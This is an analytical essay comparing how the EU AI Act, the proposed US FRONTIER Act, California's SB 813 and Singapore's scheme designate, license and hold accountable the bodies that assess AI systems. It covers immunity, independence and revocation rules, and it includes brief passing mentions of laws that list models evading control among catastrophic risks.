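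Biometric systems have a stricter rule. Suppose another company sells software that infers shoppers' emotions from video. If the company has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements, it may either assess itself or use a notified body. If no such standards or specifications exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. It may pick any notified body in the EU with the right scope.

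The notified body would start from the company's own records, but it has more power to go beyond them than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. Under Annex VII of the Act, if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out its own adequate tests. It can also access the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, which keeps private certifiers out of some of the most sensitive cases.

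AI in a regulated product goes through the conformity assessment set by that product's law. For example, software that marks suspected tumours on X-rays is a medical device that EU law already requires a notified body to assess, and that assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Other product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, they keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

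Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for AI in products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This rule is sensible for a system with a narrow task, but it relies on the developer being able to predict how the system will change.

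### The position in December 2026

The Commission keeps the official list of notified bodies. The available evidence suggests that few certifiers, if any, were on it under the AI Act by December 2026. BSI was still working towards designation. DEKRA described itself in March as "now authorized" to assess biometric AI, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated the claim, but DEKRA had announced only an accreditation. The Digital Omnibus states that only certifiers designated under the Act can carry out the Act's conformity assessments, apart from a temporary arrangement for regulated products.

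The delay is partly because many governments have been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Sixteen of the 27 member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that supervise the Act, according to a November 2026 Politico report relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Six, including Austria and Belgium, had still not chosen one, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Hanane Taidi, who heads the certifiers' trade association TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that certifiers could not be notified until these national structures were in place.

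This matters less to developers than one might expect from the numbers. An Austrian developer can use a Dutch notified body, so a handful of well-run authorities could designate enough notified bodies for the whole EU. It matters more to certifiers, which have to apply to the authority in the country where they are established.

Harmonised standards are also late. In March 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported delays in publishing them. When the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July, it cited the late standards and the missing authorities as reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules on notified bodies were not postponed, so certifiers can already apply wherever an authority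 is ready.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when standards appear. If there are still no harmonised standards or common specifications for biometric systems in December 2027, every developer that has to certify such a system will need a notified body. This would increase demand for notified bodies just as the first ones were starting work.

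The Digital Omnibus is also meant to increase the supply of certifiers. A certifier that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application, if the product law allows it. A certifier with designations under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. This part of the system no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

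Notified bodies that already work under product laws received a temporary power to assess the AI in those products, provided their authorities have checked them against the Act's criteria on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Digital Omnibus describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for these products begin. A body still waiting for its designation might then have to stop assessing AI.

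Before the Digital Omnibus was adopted, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and have them assess all the medical AI that needs a certificate. Team-NB's members would benefit from a longer transition, but their concern is plausible given how medical device certification has gone.

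### The queue for medical devices

Medical devices show what can happen when the law requires certificates faster than notified bodies can issue them. The EU has 51 active notified bodies under its Medical Device Regulation and the related regulation on diagnostic tests, with an estimated 15,000 or more applications waiting, or about 300 for each body. In a Commission survey, 71% of notified bodies said a product certificate under the Medical Device Regulation takes more than 13 months. These figures come from *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to speed up notified bodies' work.

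Conformo says that assessing a device's technical documentation may take six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, and that most of the remaining months go on questions to the manufacturer and waiting for answers. It therefore argues that a shortage of reviewers is not the main cause of the delay. Conformo has an obvious interest in this explanation, since its product looks for gaps in applications. If it is right, though, getting complete applications would shorten the queue more than designating more notified bodies. Developers of biometric AI may also submit incomplete applications, because many of them have never prepared a file for a notified body.

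The EU has responded with binding time limits for medical device assessments, which apply from 25 February 2027. From 2028, each notified body must also publish its median time to certification. A time limit can make a notified body work faster, but it could also encourage it to turn away difficult applications or examine them less closely.

Biometric AI is a much smaller market than medical devices, so it may never have a queue this long. The risk of a long queue is greater for AI inside medical devices, because the same notified bodies will have to take on the AI Act's requirements on top of their present work. That route could also change again, because the European Commission (2025) proposed revising the medical device rules in a way that would amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The Digital Omnibus, however, left medical devices on the list of products that must meet the Act's requirements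 directly.

If notified bodies remain scarce, developers will also likely keep assessing their own systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses where they do so now. The Commission has the power to require assessment by notified bodies for these uses, but it must first consider whether those bodies have the capacity.

### Why general-purpose models are outside the system

None of this applies to the models that frontier developers train. EU product law requires a product to be safe for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and other companies build it into thousands of products. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for such models, and developers need no certificate from a notified body before releasing one.

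The Commission supervises these developers directly through its AI Office. All of them must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic" risks, such as large-scale misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine their developers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

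Outside evaluators have a role under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which developers can sign voluntarily. The code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but if the Commission has judged the code adequate, developers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer has independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

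To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience testing models. They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. After release, the developer should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model so they can keep looking for problems.

These criteria fit frontier models better than those in Article 31 because they require skill in model evaluation. But no authority checks the evaluators before they start. The developer chooses them and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office. The code also has no equivalent of the notification procedure, which lets other governments object to an assessor, and no designation that an authority can withdraw. Its exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator gives them little reason to help increase the number of evaluators.

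A frontier developer could still need an assessment by a notified body if it built a high-risk product on its own model, such as an emotion-recognition service with no harmonised standard to follow. Under the Digital Omnibus, the developer would apply to the Commission, because the AI Office is responsible for assessing such systems before they go on sale. The Commission would have a notified body do the assessment on its behalf, and could take the work away immediately if the body did it badly. The developer would pay the notified body directly, but the Commission would apparently choose it. The certificate would cover the emotion-recognition service, and the underlying model would remain under the AI Office's supervision.

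## The case for licensing by a government AI office

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, a government decides which outcomes it wants and how much risk it will accept. It then licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry must hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients, but any that fail to deliver the outcomes lose their licences.

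For example, a government might set a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars. One private regulator might examine the cars' software before each update, while another monitored the cars on the road. The government could compare the accident rates, so it wouldn't need to know in advance which method was better.

Accreditation bodies such as UKAS and ANAB judge a certifier by its staff, its procedures and a sample of its work. If a company it certified later causes harm, that may prompt questions, but the certifier does not lose its accreditation for that reason alone.

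The closest attempt to turn the idea into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The largest AI developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), or verifier, and each verifier would need a federal licence.

### What supporters expect from licensing

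Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and then freezing them will not work (Fathom, 2026). The bill instead sets a goal, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets verifiers improve their methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal to date on frontier AI, partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 has started slowly even though it does not involve testing models, which supports their case.

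Supporters also doubt that a government agency could do the assessments itself. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written about an earlier draft, describes private organisations as inherently more agile than a federal regulator. "Inherently" is too strong, since a private firm can become as rigid as an agency. The argument about staff is better, because a verifier could use fees from some of the world's richest firms to offer the salaries that good evaluators earn at AI companies. Trahan's office put the American AI safety institute's whole appropriation at $15 million a year, and the Associated Press reported only $10 million in November.

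A licensing law can also give assessors powers that accreditation cannot. Under the bill, a developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who lacks the access it needs can only refuse to go ahead with the audit.

Developers might choose the least demanding verifier, and supporters of licensing rely on the threat of verifiers losing their licences to prevent this. Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom developed this model of verification and has promoted it across the country, so it is not a neutral judge. But the power to revoke is the most important feature, because without a credible threat of revocation, licensing would be a stricter form of accreditation with a captive market.

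### Which developers would need a verifier

The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must evade control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or provide help with a weapon that is not publicly available. The bill does not cover bias, privacy or everyday errors.

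A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its other duties depend on the combined finances of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
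| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

In the compliance audit, an outside firm checks whether the developer followed its own frontier AI framework, the written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. That firm needs relevant competence but no licence. The verifier, also an outside body, judges whether the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. Its assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

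A company's revenue is a crude measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded company with little revenue could train the most capable model in the world and never need a verifier. The government could not correct this by regulation, because the bill allows it only to raise the thresholds.

### Applying for a licence

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act changed their minds about who should issue licences. They had published a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have had the American AI safety institute, then called CAISI, license verifiers. For this work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the institute would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, fees from verifiers and large developers, and freedom to pay technical experts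 above normal government scales.

The introduced bill makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing and does not mention the institute. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, whereas the president normally appoints under secretaries with the Senate's consent. The bill contains no budget for licensing and no special hiring powers. The sponsors split the June draft into several bills, so they may be seeking the money in another one, but an office without specialists would struggle to make the judgements described below.

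Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on licensing. Each applicant would then file a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and developers change
- any subcontractors it would use
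- the technical qualifications of its own staff and its subcontractors'.

The plan describes how the assessor would do the work in much more detail than ISO/IEC 42006 requires. A verifier would have to propose and defend its own method, whereas an accredited certifier applies one that a standards committee wrote. Subcontracting would help a small firm do this, because it could hire specialists in biological weapons, for example, for part of an assessment. The firm would remain responsible for their work, and they would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

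To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could meet the second condition if it were read literally, because an assessor can find a weakness and recommend a remedy, but only the developer can change the model. The Under Secretary would probably have to read the condition loosely, as requiring a plan that would reveal inadequate safeguards if followed.

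A strict reading would also keep the rest of the scheme from taking effect. Developers have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so if no verifier qualified, no developer would ever have to hire one. Tying the deadline to the first license at least avoids the European problem of legal duties that start before there are enough notified bodies. However, one licensed verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer.

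The licensing rules must also provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could help a generalist office spot a weak testing plan. The bill does not specify who may sit on a panel, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers or hope to be hired as verifiers.

### Losing a licence

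The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following.

| Ground | What the Under Secretary must find |
|---|---|
| Misleading plan | The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate |
| Departure from the plan | The verifier fails to follow its plan in a way that materially impairs its work |
| Lost independence | A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry |
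| Bad outcome | Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation |
| Obsolete methods | Technology has moved on so far that its methods can no longer verify acceptable mitigation |
| Breach of duty | It has failed to comply with its obligations under the Act's section on verification |

Accreditation bodies already act on versions of most of these grounds. Only the outcome ground comes from Hadfield and Clark, and it is severe. Suppose a verifier concludes that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are adequate, and outside researchers then find a simple way around them. If the Under Secretary decides that the model fails the standard, the verifier loses its licence, even if it used the best tests available.

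There is one exception. The verifier must prove that it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrective action. It must also prove that the failure happened because the developer did not take that action, and not because of any deficiency in the verifier's own work. The exception protects verifiers that give unwelcome warnings, which a government would want to encourage. But it also gives them a reason to report every conceivable weakness and recommend every conceivable remedy, so that they can point to a warning whatever goes wrong. Developers and officials would then have trouble telling the serious findings from the defensive ones.

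Catastrophes are also much harder to use as a measure of a verifier's performance than car accidents. If each of five models had a 1% chance a year of causing one, and the risks were independent, a verifier that had wrongly approved all five would still have roughly even odds of a clean record after 14 years. The bill deals with this by defining the outcome as a level of risk, so the Under Secretary need not wait for a disaster. But the Under Secretary then has to judge how risky the model is, which is the technical work the scheme was meant to pass to private firms.

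The Under Secretary's office could order further assessments at any time, including one to reproduce a verifier's findings, which it could presumably assign to a different verifier. Revocation would still be awkward to use. A verifier would lose its licence for all of its clients after one bad outcome, whereas authorities under the EU's AI Act can restrict or suspend a designation. The bill also sets no transition period for clients left without a verifier. If only two or three firms held licences, an Under Secretary might try hard to avoid finding that one of them had failed.

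### One assessment, from report to response

A verifier would have to report on a developer at least every six months, but could choose to report more often. Each report would describe the methods used, any limits on the verifier's access, the weaknesses found and the corrective action needed. The lead assessor would sign it and certify that it omits nothing material and that the verifier has no conflicts of interest.

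| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Verifier | Sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 15 March (day 14) | Developer | Tells the verifier in writing what corrective action it has taken or intends to take |
| 22 March (7 days later) | Verifier | Gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that action is adequate |
| 31 March (day 30) | Developer | Sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the verifier's report |
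| 1 September at the latest | Verifier | Delivers its next report |

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time is a sensible precaution, because the developer cannot press for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The opinion that follows is weaker evidence, because the verifier has a week to judge plans that the developer may not have started to carry out, and it might not report on the results until September.

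Between regular reports, a verifier that learned its earlier conclusion no longer held would have seven days to file a supplemental report. A newly discovered capability or a material change to the model could prompt one. The developer would reply within seven days, the verifier would give its opinion within another seven, and both documents would reach the Under Secretary by day 21.

If a verifier determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

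The bill leaves a large gap in enforcement between routine reports and emergencies. Suppose a verifier tells a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, but no catastrophe is imminent. The developer would have to answer and publish, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Yet the bill's section on verification has no penalty for answering and changing nothing, though the licensing rules might add one. The verifier also cannot block a release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Even Fathom wants the sponsors to give officials more ways to make companies close safety gaps early.

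### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verifiers assess developers against a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and the Under Secretary uses the same standard to grant and revoke licences. The bill defines it as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each.

Nobody knows how to do this calculation for a frontier model. Suppose one verifier estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The first expects 100 deaths a year and the second expects one. Both estimates might be defensible, since there is no record of similar events. The verifiers would then have to weigh these deaths against benefits such as faster drug research and higher productivity. An expert in biological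 weapons has no special ability to forecast these benefits, and would probably rely on figures from the developer.

Another flaw in the test is that it weighs a model's total benefits against its remaining risk, so the more valuable a model is, the more danger the test allows. A very useful model could pass even if its developer neglected a cheap safeguard that would have saved thousands of lives on average. A better test would be whether further safeguards are worth their cost.

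Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks without a formula set by law, but they have clinical trials, and verifiers have nothing comparable for catastrophes. A fixed numerical limit might still be no better, because developers and verifiers could argue just as long about whether a model met it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which could narrow the disagreement. Those requirements might come to matter more than the definition, in which case the government would be deciding a good deal about method after all.

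### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill bars all claims against a verifier, under federal and state law, for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed while it held a licence. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's "willful misconduct", so a business whose systems the model destroyed in a catastrophe could not sue the verifier.

The exception is narrow even for the injured. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, under which negligence and even recklessness are not enough. Victims would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. A verifier that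 had acted in line with its duties and the government's rules could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct.

One reason for some protection is that damages for a catastrophe could reach billions of dollars, far more than an assessment firm could pay or probably insure against. Competent firms might stay out of the market if one mistake could ruin them. Victims could still sue the developer, which gets no such immunity under the bill.

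Near-total immunity goes well beyond what that argument justifies. Congress could cap a verifier's liability, or require insurance up to a set amount, as the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42006 do in different ways. An insurer would then have a financial stake in the quality of the verifier's work. The bill requires no insurance, and its civil penalties for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. Revocation of its licence is therefore almost the only sanction a careless verifier faces. Even revocation would not help the victims, because immunity depends on whether the verifier was licensed when it made the assessment.

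### Independence from the AI industry

An applicant for a licence would have to be independent of the whole AI industry. The ISO rules are narrower and concentrate on a certifier's ties to its own clients. But each very large developer would choose and retain its own verifier, and presumably pay it. A firm that depends on fees from AI developers is not independent of the industry in any ordinary sense, so the Under Secretary would have to decide which kinds of dependence to tolerate.

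The bill gives little guidance on verifiers' independence. The licensing rules must make verifiers disclose where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. For the annual compliance audit, the bill itself bans payment that depends on the result and bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. It contains no such bans for verifiers, although they make the more important judgement. The Under Secretary could add both by regulation, and it would be surprising if the rules left them out.

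Fixed fees would not remove the pressure. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the financial thresholds for a very large developer, so a verifier might depend on one client for a third or more of its income. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing its verifier after a critical report. Experience with auditors in other industries suggests this kind of pressure is real. The bill also sets no waiting period before a verifier's employees may work for a developer, or the reverse.

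Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. That would preserve what the verifier saw but would not require developers to record their safety decisions as they make them.

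The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. The sponsors evidently expect problems in these areas. The reports would give Congress early warning of a captured market, but only a new law or new rules could fix it.

### The bill's status in December 2026

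The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

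The two lead sponsors have since come to disagree, mainly over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Illinois is due to require annual independent audits from 2028. California's voluntary scheme for verifiers might survive, because it places no duty on developers.

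This trade-off has divided people who like the rest of the plan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption of state laws. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. They also dropped a clause that would have ended the preemption after three years.

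On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill under which stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the bill would also expand independent verification, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such orders would cover many of the cases between a routine report and an emergency. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

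The original bill, H.R. 9925, will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. If it lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which favours Trahan's version over the original. Ted Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing and would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

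Even if the new Congress passed the July text on its first day and the president signed it at once, the licensing rules would not be due until early July 2027. Developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, so none would need one before July 2028 unless the new office worked faster than the law required.

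## The case for voluntary recognition: California and Singapore

Supporters of voluntary recognition want governments to endorse good certifiers without requiring anyone to hire one. The federal licensing bill would instead require the largest developers to hire a verifier, even if no one had much experience with verification by then.

California chose voluntary recognition in September 2026 with SB 813. Singapore also has a voluntary scheme, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, with criteria for both a tester's technical ability and the company itself. Testers are probably the easiest kind of assessor to recognise, because an authority could give them an AI application with known faults and count the faults they find. California has the harder task of recognising organisations that are good at assessing the risks of AI in general.

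### Why start without a mandate

A government that wants to require AI audits needs auditors, but auditors need paying clients before they can hire and train staff. California's legislators have run into this problem several times. An early version of SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, would have required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. An early version of SB 243, on companion chatbots, also required audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bills. As of 1 July 2026, California had enacted no audit requirement for AI, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill.

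The committee found a likely reason in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations, who called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They complained that auditors had no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. These groups represent companies that would have had to pay for the audits, so they had a financial interest in objecting, but the committee still took the objection seriously. It concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them, what standards apply, and how auditors are held accountable. SB 813 and its companion law, AB 1405, are meant to supply that framework.

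Another argument is that governments do not yet know what to require. Anthropic took this view in 2024. It expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought workable standards had to be found by building a prototype and learning from it. A voluntary scheme also makes mistakes less harmful. If California sets a bad criterion, a good evaluator that fails it can keep working, and officials can see the problem and revise the criterion. Under a licensing law, the same mistake would shut that evaluator out of the market.

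Gathering experience takes time, though, and Anthropic has since come to think there is less of it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here". He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and for government to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

It is also unclear who would pay for a voluntary assessment. In EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the two California laws, compared SB 813 to electrical standards and to LEED, a voluntary rating for green buildings. A landlord may pay for a LEED rating because tenants want lower energy bills. But a bank choosing an AI model mostly cares whether the model handles its accounts correctly, and much less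 whether a stranger could use it to build a weapon. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so customer demand for assessments of catastrophic risk will probably be weak. Developers who volunteer are also likely to be the more careful ones.

Voters seem to want more than a voluntary scheme. In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, about three in four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California also imposed an audit requirement without waiting to learn from SB 813. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The next day he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

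### What SB 813 asks of certifiers

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. An applicant must submit:

- qualifications that demonstrate its competence
- enough information to address the agency's published criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
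- any documents the agency needs to check the application.

The agency has to write the criteria, and the law lists four that it must consider at a minimum.

| Criterion | What the agency must consider |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whether the organisation assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment |
| Staff | Whether it employs or engages people with sufficient technical expertise |
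| Conflicts of interest | Whether it identifies and manages conflicts, and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement |
| Independence | Whether it is free of the assessed party's control and does not depend on that party for its operations or management |

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the developer it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban for its verifiers.

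"Sufficient" expertise is as vague here as in the EU's AI Act, so its meaning will depend largely on the criteria the agency publishes. The agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them. It could therefore borrow the detailed rules on auditors' training in ISO/IEC 42006, or count accreditation as evidence of competence. It also has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology better than most officials, but including them gives AI companies a say in who is fit to assess those companies.

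The law is unclear on two points. First, the four criteria concern AI systems and models "in operation", so they might not cover skill in testing a model before its release. Second, the law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. However, another clause lets an IVO register with the agency without conducting compliance audits. The clause was presumably meant for nonprofits and laboratories that only test models, but the agency will have to confirm that they are eligible.

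Unlike the federal bill, SB 813 does not require an applicant's plan to ensure acceptable levels of risk. An applicant can qualify on its people, methods and independence. This is sensible in a new field, where few applicants have a record to judge, but it makes designation weaker evidence that an organisation's assessments work. SB 813 also does not require officials to watch an applicant at work, whereas ANAB does this before it accredits a certifier.

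### Losing the designation

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate records
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence
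- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last of these matters more for AI than for most kinds of audit, because an evaluator may have access to an unreleased model or to instructions for bypassing its safeguards.

None of the six leads automatically to suspension, and none depends directly on what the assessed models later do. If an IVO judged a model's safeguards adequate and the model later helped someone commit a serious attack, the agency would have to show, for example, that the IVO had been incompetent or had ignored a standard. This is fairer to evaluators than the federal bill's outcome test, but it gives them less reason to look for dangers that the accepted methods miss.

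Losing the designation would also harm an organisation less than losing a licence. It could keep its clients, as long as it stayed on the separate AB 1405 register for any work that requires registration. The extent of the harm will depend on whether clients, insurers and courts come to give weight to the title.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes changes to its application and any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

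These reports will not have to cover what IVOs find when they assess models. Legislators could learn that an organisation had changed its test for cyberattack skills but not how many models had failed it. If a voluntary scheme is meant to provide experience before rules are fixed, this is a serious omission, and the agency would do well to ask for anonymised findings.

### How the bill changed

The 2025 version of SB 813 was much more ambitious than the final law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of successive versions, which show how the bill changed.

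| | 2025 version | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| Length of designation | Three years, renewable | No fixed term |
| Main task | Certify AI models and applications, and decertify those that fall short | Assess the risks of AI systems and models |
| What the applicant offers | A plan that ensures acceptable mitigation of risk | Its qualifications and proposed methods |
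| Annual report | Includes whether existing evaluation resources and mitigation measures are adequate | Covers the organisation's own methods, governance and funding |
| Effect on lawsuits | Presumption that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The 2025 version required the applicant's plan to address dangers including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion", and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control.

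The presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification. If someone had been injured by following a certified model's dangerous advice and sued, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence to overcome that assumption. This would have helped create demand for certifiers, but partly by making it harder for people harmed by certified models to win in court. It would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier, since any valid certificate would have brought the same protection.

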